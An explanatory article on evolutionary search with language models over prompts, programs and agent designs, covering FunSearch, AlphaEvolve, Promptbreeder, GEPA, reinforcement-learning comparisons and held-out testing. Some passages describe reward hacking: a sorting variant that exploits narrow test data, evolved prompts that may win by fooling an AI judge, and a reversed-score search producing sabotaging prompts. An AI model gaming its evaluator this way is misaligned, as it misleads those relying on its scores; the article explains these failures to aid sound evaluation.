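# Evolutionary search over prompts, programs and agent designs: how it works and what it selects

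## How a search proposes, scores and keeps variants

Evolutionary search solves a problem by keeping a collection of attempted solutions, making altered copies of the better ones, testing the copies and building on those that do well. Lecture notes on coding agents from the University of Virginia call it one of the oldest ideas in artificial intelligence. For decades programmers wrote the rules for altering the copies by hand. Since 2022 researchers have increasingly used large language models to make the changes. These models are trained on huge amounts of text and code, and they answer a written request, or prompt, with new text.

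An evolutionary search can improve a program, a prompt, or an agent, which is a language model connected to tools that works on a task over many steps. Each prompt, program or agent design that the search produces is a *variant* (also called a "candidate" or "proposal"). An automatic procedure called the *evaluator* (also "scorer", "verifier" or "fitness function") runs each variant and returns a number, the *score*. A *run* is one complete search, from the starting variant to the last round.

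### The loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out the core of Google DeepMind's program-search system in six lines of code. In plainer words, and with a start and a finish added, the procedure is:

```
archive = [starting variant, with its score]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent  = choose(archive)
    prompt  = instructions + parent + its score + other earlier variants
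    variant = language_model(prompt)
    score   = evaluator(variant)
    archive.add(variant, score)

return the highest-scoring variant in the archive
```

The *archive* is the stored collection of earlier variants, and a *parent* is a variant that the search picks from it as the basis for a new one. A search that always picks the top scorer tends to use its whole budget refining one idea. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve draws on two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts variants into niches by some trait, such as program length, and keeps the best in each, so a short program competes only with other short programs. The other method divides the archive into "islands" that evolve largely separately. Archive space is also limited, so the pipeline that *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes ranks the programs in a full archive by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some of them.

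*Mutation* is the step in which the language model writes a new variant from one or more existing ones. Often the model returns only the passages to change and their replacements. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) uses these small edits, full rewrites and "crossover", in which the model combines two programs from the archive. It also screens out near-copies. If a new program is too similar to an existing one by a numerical measure, a second model judges whether the difference is meaningful. In most of these systems, the model writes each variant in a single response to one prompt. AVO, which NVIDIA published in March 2026 and the Virginia notes describe, gives the whole step to a coding agent, which can try an edit, read the error messages and try again before submitting a variant.

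For programs, the evaluator is usually ordinary code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as deterministic code that runs a program and assigns it a number. Formally, it is a function *h* that gives each variant one or more scores, which the search tries to maximize. If the problem is to find the largest network with some property, *h* runs the variant to get a network, checks the property and returns the network's size. Evaluators that take a lot of computing time often start with easy tests and run harder ones only on the variants that do well.

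The search can rewrite the variant but not the evaluator. In AlphaEvolve, markers in the file enclose the block of code that the model may edit, and the rest stays as the user wrote it. The score is still only a proxy for what the designers want. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) notes that in its own mathematical searches, AlphaEvolve optimises whatever objective the fixed code measures.

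A *generation* is one round of choosing parents, mutating them and scoring the results. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a typical search repeats this loop hundreds to thousands of times from a single starting program. To test whether the archive helps, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program at every step. The results were clearly worse for the same amount of computing on both problems they tried, one about multiplying matrices and one about packing spheres.

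### Three generations of a sorting function

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. A person supplies variant A, a bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring numbers until none are out of place. The evaluator runs each variant on 100 lists of different lengths and gives one point for each list sorted correctly. If all 100 are correct, it adds the variant's speed divided by A's speed to the score.

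| Generation | Variant | Parent | What changed | Lists correct | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | none | Bubble sort, written by a person | 100 | 1× | 101 |
| 1 | B | A | Stops once a pass makes no swaps | 100 | 1.1× | 101.1 |
| 1 | C | A | Splits the list around one value and sorts each part, but loses repeated numbers | 30 | not counted | 30 |
| 2 | D | C | Keeps repeated numbers | 100 | 40× | 140 |
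| 2 | E | B | Sweeps the list in alternating directions | 100 | 1.3× | 101.3 |
| 3 | F | D | Uses a simpler method on very short parts | 100 | 50× | 150 |
| 3 | G | D | Counts how often each whole number from 0 to 999 occurs | 100 | 200× | 300 |

C is the worst variant in the table, so a search that kept only its top scorer would have dropped it and gone on trimming bubble sort. This search kept C in its archive and included the lists C got wrong in the next prompt, and one small repair produced D. The *lineage* of F, the chain of parents from the first variant to F, is A, C, D, F.

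G wins by a wide margin, but it works only on whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are all that the 100 test lists contain. It fails on 3.5 or −2. G is an *exploit*, a variant (or a trick inside one) that raises the score without doing the intended task. The literature also calls this reward hacking or objective hacking. The usual check is a *held-out test*, a set of tasks that the search never uses for selection. A held-out test that included decimals would expose G, but G would pass if the lists came from the same source as the first hundred.

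### What the language model changed

Genetic programming, the older method of evolving code, follows the same loop with a cruder mutation step. A standard version treats the program as a branching tree, picks a point at random and replaces the branch there with a randomly generated one. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out that altering the code letter by letter would be even worse, because the number of possible changes becomes enormous. Random edits are made without regard to what the code is for, and most of them break it.

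Language models began to replace random edits in June 2022, with *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman et al.). Lehman and colleagues argued that a model trained on code, including the successive changes programmers make to it, can approximate the changes a person would be likely to make. Their model was trained on code changes paired with the short notes programmers attach to them. To mutate a program, the search gave the model that program and a vague note, such as "made changes to the code", and the model generated a change to match. The main experiment combined the model with MAP-Elites and produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs, each of which built a simulated walking robot.

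A year later, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) compared random edits with edits by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*. They generated 1,000 edits of each of several kinds to JCodec, a Java video library, and excluded those that left the code unchanged. Of the random edits that copied, deleted, replaced or swapped statements, 91 of 967 (9%) passed all the library's tests, as did 166 of 860 random insertions (19%). GPT-3.5 passed with 292 of 645 edits (45%) when given a moderately detailed prompt, but produced nothing usable in 1,000 attempts with a bare one.

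Those figures slightly overstate the model's performance because it proposed some edits more than once. If each distinct edit is counted once, 154 of the model's edits passed the tests, compared with 161 of the random insertions. When Brownlee and colleagues then searched for faster code, the model found more improvements, but random statement edits produced the largest one, 508 milliseconds against the model's best of 395.

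Models newer than GPT-3.5 have less trouble writing code that runs, but repetition is still a major difficulty. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) had newer models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, mutate small programs in chains of 300 steps, accepting every valid result so that selection played no part. The models always produced a valid program within a few retries. But in 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared, with only details such as "left" and "right" swapped. Replacing program branches at random caused no comparable narrowing. The programs were tiny and written in a purpose-built language, so the exact figures may not carry over to large codebases, but the result helps explain why so many systems use niches, islands and duplicate filters.

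Each mutation also takes far longer when a language model writes it. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) compared runs on a toy algebra problem with 300 evaluations. Classical genetic programming took a tenth of a second, while a version that used GPT-3.5 to write and vary the solutions took about twelve minutes. Researchers who use language models this way hope that the search will need far fewer attempts.

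### Prompts, programs and scaffolds

The loop is much the same whatever it searches over, and the main difference is what the evaluator runs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve search over programs, so their evaluators execute the code and measure the result. Promptbreeder searches over prompts, so its evaluator gives each prompt to a language model with a set of questions and counts the right answers.

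A search can also vary an agent's *scaffold*, or harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code that surround a language model and make it an agent. To score a scaffold, the evaluator runs the whole agent on a batch of tasks and counts how many it completes. A *self-modifying agent* edits its own scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own source code.

The boundaries between prompts, programs and agent designs are loose, since an agent's scaffold is itself a program and contains prompts. Some projects search over only one part of the scaffold. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) evolves the code that condenses an agent's past steps into a short working state, and cites similar work on long-term memory. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) instead treats scaffold, memory, training data and evaluator settings as one versioned bundle, which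 each round may revise. Scores for prompts and agents are also noisier than scores for programs, because an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, while a program such as a sorting function gives the same output every time.

### How this differs from training

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Hemberg and colleagues write a model's answer as *response = f(prompt | Θ)*, where Θ stands for the weights. The searches described here keep Θ fixed and change the prompt or the code that runs around the model.

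A language model keeps no memory between prompts, so everything one generation passes to the next must be stored as text in the archive. A person can delete that text, give it to a different model, or read it and compare a variant with its parent line by line, which isn't possible with a change in weights.

Search and model training are not always separate. Lehman and colleagues used the robot programs from their search as training data for another model, and Novikov and colleagues mention later work that keeps adjusting the model's weights during the search. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, records of successful attempts can also be used to train the next version of the model.

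### Where people act

People do most of their work before the run. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer gives AlphaEvolve task instructions, starting code and an evaluator. Someone must also decide when the search should stop and write the templates it uses to build prompts.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, watched 11 mathematicians use AlphaEvolve over three months and more than 2,300 experiments. The mathematicians typically began with a short description in English. An AI assistant then drafted the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator, so a model often wrote even the scoring code, which the user checked and corrected. The mathematicians then ran a quick trial on their side before launching the search.

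Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish an inner loop, in which the system writes and scores programs without human input, from an outer loop, in which a person sets the goal and interprets the results. The mathematicians checked the score charts several times on the first day of a run, mainly to make sure the experiment was still working. After that, they checked about once a day or left it alone for several days.

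Finally, the mathematicians judged the winning variant. They looked at the mathematical object it had produced, pictures of that object and short AI-written summaries to decide whether the progress was real. They rarely read the code, which could run to more than a thousand lines. Often the progress was not real, and they changed the setup and started again. One participant logged a string of short runs on a single problem, each with a revised setup, before the first run that lasted for days.

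## Evolving prompts

The wording of a prompt can strongly affect how many questions a language model answers correctly, and the best wording is hard to predict. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an early attempt to automate the choice, had a model write a batch of prompts from a few solved examples, tested them all and kept the best. Its developers also tried repeating the process, but dropped the repetition because quality levelled off after about three rounds. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) introduced an evolutionary search designed to keep improving for longer.

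### Promptbreeder

In Google DeepMind's Promptbreeder, each variant usually contains two *task prompts*, which guide the model as it answers questions, and one *mutation prompt*, an instruction for rewriting the task prompts. The model receives a question with the first task prompt and writes out its working, then receives that working with the second task prompt and gives a final answer. In some runs, the variant also includes a few worked answers that turned out to be correct, as examples.

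Promptbreeder starts each run from a short description of the task. For school maths problems, the description was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". Promptbreeder adds a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", and the model combines these into a task prompt. Promptbreeder repeats this to produce a starting population of 50 variants.

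The search then holds a series of binary tournaments:

1. Pick two variants at random.
2. Score each one on 100 random questions from the training set.
3. Copy the winner, mutate the copy and write it over the loser.

Each generation pairs off the whole population, and a typical run lasts 20 to 30 generations. Because winners replace losers, a trick that raises the score spreads just as a real improvement does.

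For each mutation, Promptbreeder picks one of nine operators at random. They fall into five classes:

| Class | How it makes the change |
|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The model writes a task prompt from the task description alone, or rewrites the parent's task prompt as its mutation prompt directs |
| Estimation of distribution | The model reads a list of prompts from the population, or of past winners in the lineage, and continues it |
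| Hypermutation | The model writes a new mutation prompt, then uses it to rewrite the task prompt |
| Lamarckian mutation | The model reads working that led to a correct answer and guesses the instruction behind it |
| Crossover and context shuffling | The search swaps in a task prompt from another variant, or changes the worked examples |

One of the list-based operators orders the prompts from worst to best, but its instruction deliberately states that the best comes first. Without this false statement, the model tended to write something too close to the last entry.

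In an ordinary mutation, the model receives a mutation prompt *M* followed by a task prompt *P* and writes a new task prompt, *P′ = LLM(M + P)*. Hypermutation, the unusual part of the design, rewrites the mutation prompt itself, *M′ = LLM(H + M)*, where *H* is the sentence "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The model then immediately uses *M′* to rewrite the variant's task prompt. *M′* has no score of its own, so it survives only if the task prompt it produces scores well.

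The evidence that this improved the search is mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one form of hypermutation produced a variant better than its parent 42% of the time, compared with 12% for direct mutation. But the most successful evolved mutation prompt was almost identical to *H*, and the third most successful closely matched an entry in the starting list. In smaller runs, removing hypermutation usually lowered the scores, but removing the varied starting prompts lowered them more.

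Promptbreeder did better than most methods of its time. With Google's PaLM 2-L model, it scored 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for OPRO (another automatic method), 77.9% for APE and 60.5% for the handwritten prompt Plan-and-Solve+. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, Promptbreeder scored 62.2% and APE 45.7%. It also recognised hate speech with 89% accuracy, up from 80% with a simple handwritten prompt.

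Some of the winning prompts are unlikely to have occurred to a person. The best for GSM8K was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. For a set of addition and subtraction problems, the second task prompt was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." One prompt for translating English into German was a line of machine code.

Odd wording in an evolved prompt is sometimes nonsense rather than a clever discovery. The machine code came from a run that also evolved worked examples. Fernando and colleagues found that in such runs the examples accounted for most of the performance, while the task prompts often drifted into nonsense. Selection does little to remove nonsense that doesn't lower the score.

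### GEPA

Promptbreeder rewrites a prompt without showing the model the answers that the prompt got wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) bases its search on those failures. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and newer methods are often compared with it. It can improve a system with several prompts, such as one that writes search queries and then summarises the results.

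Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, and one of its prompts to rewrite.
2. Run the parent on three training tasks and record the *execution trace*, which includes the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the results.
3. Have the evaluator return a score and a written comment, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that the system failed to find.
4. Ask a language model to read the traces and comments, diagnose what went wrong and write a better prompt.
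5. Run the new variant on the same three tasks. If it does no better than its parent, discard it. If it does better, score it on a larger set of selection tasks and add it to the archive.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the variant with the highest average score on the selection tasks. To choose parents during the search, it instead picks at random among the variants that score best on at least one task, favouring those that lead on more tasks.

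Suppose the archive holds three prompts, each scored out of 100 on four tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Tasks led | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90** | **80** | **70** | 10 | 62.5 | 3 | 75% |
| B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 57.5 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 20 | 30 | 20 | **90** | 40 | 1 | 25% |

A search that kept the two variants with the best average scores would keep A and B and discard C. But B is mostly a weaker version of A, while C contains something that works on task 4, where A and B fail. GEPA gives C a one-in-four chance of being the next parent, so a later variant may keep what works on task 4 and fix the rest.

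B stays in the archive but cannot be a parent unless that changes. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that GEPA's pruning affects only the choice of parents. A prompt that ties for the lead on a task also cannot be a parent if another prompt is at least as good on every task and better on one.

The method can also exclude the prompt with the best average from being a parent. A fourth prompt that scored 65 on every task would have the highest average in the table, and GEPA would return it if the search ended there. But it could never be a parent, because it would not lead on any task.

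To test the selection rule, Agrawal and colleagues changed only how the search chose parents, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four benchmarks. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts. Always choosing the variant with the best average raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the top four raised it by 5.1.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that it becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a widely used version called GRPO, which has the model try each task several times and favours the attempts that beat the group's average. They measured the budget in *rollouts*, each of which is one run of the system on one task, with its score. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per benchmark. The scores below are percentages on held-out tests with Qwen3 8B:

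| Benchmark | What the system does | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answers questions using several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | Follows exact rules about its output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | Finds the documents needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Consults an outside model without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
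| AIME-2025 | Solves competition maths problems | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solves varied maths problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored six points higher than GRPO on average, with about a sixth of the rollouts. Most of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that depend on finding documents, where GRPO improved little. GEPA had no clear advantage on the two maths benchmarks. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, but only by about two of the test's 30 problems.

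The result doesn't show that evolving prompts beats reinforcement learning in general. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects have trained models with up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and GRPO might have caught up with a larger budget. Their main comparison also trained only a small set of added weights, which takes fewer computing resources, although they found a similar gap on HoVer when they trained all the weights.

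GEPA also works on models whose weights the user cannot change. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on the same six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%, and the runs cost $86 in total.

### What the prompts contain

GEPA's prompts read more like a manual than like Promptbreeder's odd fragments. For HotpotQA, the starting prompt for the second search query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query". The evolved version runs to about a page. It explains that the first search usually finds documents about only one part of the question, tells the model to look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question, and gives an example about the population of Madeira.

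Such details appear because GEPA instructs the model that rewrites the prompts to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task". One awkward result is that the evolved prompt for PUPA, which is meant to protect privacy, includes a person's full name, apparently copied from a training query, as an example of what to remove.

Evolved prompts also tend to grow. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA rewrote the instructions for a model that reviews another model's use of software tools. The prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens (short pieces of text), gaining error criteria, advice on unusual cases and checklists. The system's two scores were 1.5 and 2.8 points higher than with the handwritten prompt.

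Some gains come from learning what form of answer the evaluator will accept. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to format multiple-choice answers in a particular way. Answers that had nearly matched the answer key now matched it, so part of the 5.6-point gain came from better formatting.

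A search can also make a prompt worse if the score rewards that. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score and looked for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. The resulting prompt mixed the original instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of filling it in.

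### Held-out tests

A prompt can also win by luck. If a search scores several prompts on a few questions and keeps the best, the winner is likely to have had an easy time with those particular questions, and its score will overstate how good it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its average size when each generation uses fresh questions:

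*overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ*

Here *σ* is the spread of the measured gains among the new variants, *h²* is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the variants, and *κ* depends on the number of variants and is about 1.03 for four. If four variants have measured gains with a spread of 10 points, and a fifth of the variance comes from real differences, the winner's measured gain will be about 8 points too large.

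Most searches reuse the same questions in every generation, so Hu and Tang also measured the effect directly. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and checked the results on 600 held-out questions. The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements. In another experiment, with 16 selection questions, GEPA's measured gain was as much as 26 points too high. Agrawal and colleagues used 45 to 300 selection tasks, and their published scores come from tests separate from those tasks, so this bias does not inflate the scores in the table above.

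Some of the gain usually carries over to new questions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found that 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions used during the search and 5.2 points on held-out ones. Most of the prompts did not contain copied questions. Of the 19 that the study checked for copying, 16 had no run of eight words from the benchmark examples.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used a tougher held-out test. The search used only 24 tasks to choose a prompt for an agent that researches a topic and writes a report with citations. The test had 500 tasks, none on a topic used in the search. The score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks. The study attributes the shortfall to selecting from a small sample with a noisy judge. When the judge is a language model, an evolved prompt may also be selected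 because its outputs fool the judge.

Specific advice can lower accuracy on new questions. *GEPA*'s instructions call for as many task-specific facts as possible, but an optimizing agent working on competition maths in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) noted that such additions hurt accuracy on validation questions even when they helped on the training ones. It spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt.

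Evolved prompts can also be tested on harder versions of a task. *TextReg* (2026) took prompts that two other automatic methods, TextGrad and REVOLVE, had improved on one set of problems and tried them on related but different sets. The prompts often did worse than a standard request to reason step by step. With Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, REVOLVE's prompts did worse on all six sets.

### Other models

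Agrawal and colleagues also tested the prompts that GEPA had evolved for Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 when GEPA evolved prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. This suggests that much of the advice was about the tasks rather than one model's quirks. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), which used a different search method, similarly found that most prompts still helped when another model used them, but that they were specific to the task.

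Other results are less encouraging. *APO-DD* (2026) evolved prompts for separating tangled conversations in a chat log. Some of the prompts that helped Qwen3.5-9B made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the starting prompt.

A prompt's gain on one model does not reliably predict how well it will transfer to others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested the best prompts from seven models on other models, using the same chess puzzles. Jev 1.13's prompt improved all seven other models, raising DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5% to 17.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's prompt had produced the largest gain on its own model, but it made five of the seven others worse.

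### Simpler methods

Several studies from 2026 question whether the evolutionary machinery is worthwhile. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) returns to APE's recipe. A model sees a few random solved examples and writes a prompt, which the search keeps if it beats the best so far. The method doesn't derive new prompts from earlier ones or diagnose failures.

On the six benchmarks that Agrawal and colleagues used, this method matched GEPA's average with GPT-4.1 Mini. It needed an average of 1,761 rollouts per benchmark, against GEPA's 3,936, and cost about a third less. GEPA was six points ahead on HotpotQA and also led on LiveBench-Math, but the simpler method scored higher on instruction-following tasks. The comparison is based on a single run, and the two methods had different budgets.

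*Lineage Is Memory* (2026) reports that GEPA uses 85% to 98% of its tokens on scoring and the rest on diagnosing failures and rewriting prompts. A simpler loop succeeded at least as often as GEPA on four of the paper's five main tasks, and typically used less than half as many tokens.

With a small budget, GEPA may fail to improve on the original prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs limited to 250 calls returned the original five-word prompt unchanged. At 1,000 calls, only 5% did.

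Sometimes a standard handwritten prompt is enough. In the main comparison in *MAGE* (2026), a fixed prompt telling the model to reason step by step scored 70.0%, higher than any of the methods that rewrite prompts by reflecting on failures. A large gain from a search that starts with a very bare prompt can therefore be one that a person could have quickly achieved by writing a standard prompt.

Stronger models may also gain less from prompt optimization. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) tested four kinds of prompt optimizer, including GEPA, on a strong reasoning model and found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from any of them. The DeepSeek result on MATH-500 shows that prompts can still help a capable model that hasn't been told what form of answer the evaluator expects.

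Many of these comparisons come from papers that introduce one of the competing methods, as the original GEPA paper did, and the rankings vary. *PrefPO* (2026) reports that its own method led on four of nine tasks, an older optimizer called MIPROv2 on three, and GEPA on two.

On some tasks, something other than the prompt limits performance. *FAPO* (2026) describes a system that first tries to improve the prompts and changes the surrounding program if that is not enough. On HoVer, the program was not finding enough of the relevant documents, and better instructions could not fix that. The system added more rounds of searching, and the paper reports gains of 25 to 49 points.

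## Evolving programs

A search that rewrites the program around a prompt can add steps that rewording the prompt cannot. Google DeepMind published the two best-known systems of this kind, FunSearch in December 2023 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch and tried it on the *cap set problem*. Each point in this problem is a string of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points lie on a line if their digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

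With two digits there are nine points. The points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and adding any of the other five would complete a line. For example, 22 lies on a line with 00 and 11, because 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only for strings of up to six digits. With eight digits there are 6,561 points and roughly 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to try one by one.

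FunSearch looks instead for a short function, `priority`, which takes a point and returns a number. A person writes a fixed program that builds a set from it:

```
set = empty
for each point, from highest priority to lowest:
    if adding the point completes no line:
        add it to the set
score = number of points in the set
```

Only `priority` changes from one variant to the next, and the first version gives every point the same number. A bad `priority` function produces a small cap set but never an invalid one, because the fixed program rejects any point that would complete a line. The evaluator discards variants that run out of time or memory.

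Written as a list, a cap set of 512 eight-digit points takes 4,096 digits. Changing one digit moves a single point and may put three points on a line, so that the set is no longer a cap set, whereas changing one line of code in `priority` can rearrange the whole set and still produce a cap set. Short programs also tend to produce regular, symmetrical objects, and many of the best objects in mathematics are regular. FunSearch strengthens this tendency by favouring shorter programs when it picks parents. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* suggests that searching over programs may also rarely lead to the irregular, second-rate solutions where an ordinary search often gets stuck, because no simple program produces them.

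FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Only four of 140 runs reached that size. FunSearch used Codey, a fast Google model trained on code, and its results took on the order of a million responses. Each prompt contained two earlier functions, the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1, and the model wrote version 2.

People could also learn from the winning code. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as *n* increases, and FunSearch first raised the proven minimum for this growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program and noticed that it treated its twelve digit positions as four groups of three, with a symmetry inside each group. They then had FunSearch search only for objects with that kind of symmetry, which raised the minimum to 2.2202. The object behind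 this second improvement has 237,984 entries, but a few lines of code generate it. The proven maximum was 2.756, which still left a wide range for the true rate.

FunSearch also evolved a rule for a practical problem, packing items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. A standard rule, "best fit", puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. The evolved rule does this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise picks a bin where the remaining gap will be more useful. On one set of simulated problems with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more.

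The method needed a fast evaluator, a score that rises with small improvements, and a program in which one isolated part could evolve while the rest stayed fixed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave searching for mathematical proofs as an example of a task it could not handle, because it was unclear how to score partial progress.

### One program's path through AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve relaxes most of these requirements. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

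| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One function of 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a variant | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Model responses needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from stronger models | None | Better results |
| Scores | One | One or more |

One of AlphaEvolve's first tasks was to find faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that, applied twice, takes 49. A method of this type amounts to writing a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers, *T*, as a sum of *R* simple pieces:

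*T<sub>ijk</sub> = Σ<sub>r=1…R</sub> u<sub>ri</sub> v<sub>rj</sub> w<sub>rk</sub>*

*R* is the number of multiplications. Beating Strassen requires values of *u*, *v* and *w* that reproduce *T* exactly with *R* ≤ 48. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these values.

The starting program used a standard method. It picked random values, measured how far the sum was from *T*, and adjusted the values step by step to shrink the error. The search could change how the program chose starting values, the adjustment rule, the error measure and the settings.

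AlphaEvolve then builds a prompt from past programs and their scores, and a user can add equations, research papers or advice. In this case the prompt asked for solutions close to whole numbers. The model can also write some of the instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate archive, much as Promptbreeder evolves its mutation prompts.

The original system sent its prompts to two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered quickly and produced most of the ideas, while the slower, stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ones. The models usually reply with small edits called *diffs*, but the user can ask for a complete rewrite if the program is very short.

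Novikov and colleagues published the combined changes from 15 mutations of the matrix program. The evolved version uses a different rule to adjust its values, adds random noise to help it leave dead ends, and penalises values that are far from whole or half numbers. It also adds noise to *T*, which makes its target slightly wrong, but this does no harm because the evaluator scores only the final values.

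The evaluator runs each new program from several random starting points and rounds the values to whole or half numbers, so that small numerical errors cannot pass as a solution. It returns the lowest *R* that the program reached and the share of starts that reached it. Including the share rewards a program for becoming more reliable before it sets a record. The evaluator drops weak programs after the easier tests. A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, which AlphaEvolve spreads over many machines.

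Finally, the program enters the archive with its scores. The islands and niches allow an unusual program to survive alongside higher-scoring ones and appear in a later prompt. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several metrics often improved results even on the one metric they cared about, perhaps because the prompts then contained more varied examples.

Programs evolved in this way improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes. The table gives the number of multiplications for some of them, and for two sizes where AlphaEvolve only tied:

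| Matrices | School method | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 64 | 49 | 48 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 84 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 120 | 93 | 90 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 125 | 93 | 93 |

The 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers, though it also works on matrices of real numbers. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications do not extend to larger matrices. The 48-multiplication method does, because a large matrix can be treated as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller blocks, and the saving repeats at every level.

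### Use inside Google

Google's data centres run a scheduler called Borg, which assigns each computing job to a machine. A machine that runs out of memory can take no more jobs, even if much of its processing power is idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula for ranking the machines that could run a job:

*score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)*

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The last two terms favour machines where the two shares are equal. A machine where the job would take a quarter of each scores −2.5. One where it would take half the processing power but a tenth of the memory scores −5.8, so the job goes to the first machine.

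The search scored each formula in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google adopted it everywhere. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Because it only ranks machines that Borg has already approved, a bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it.

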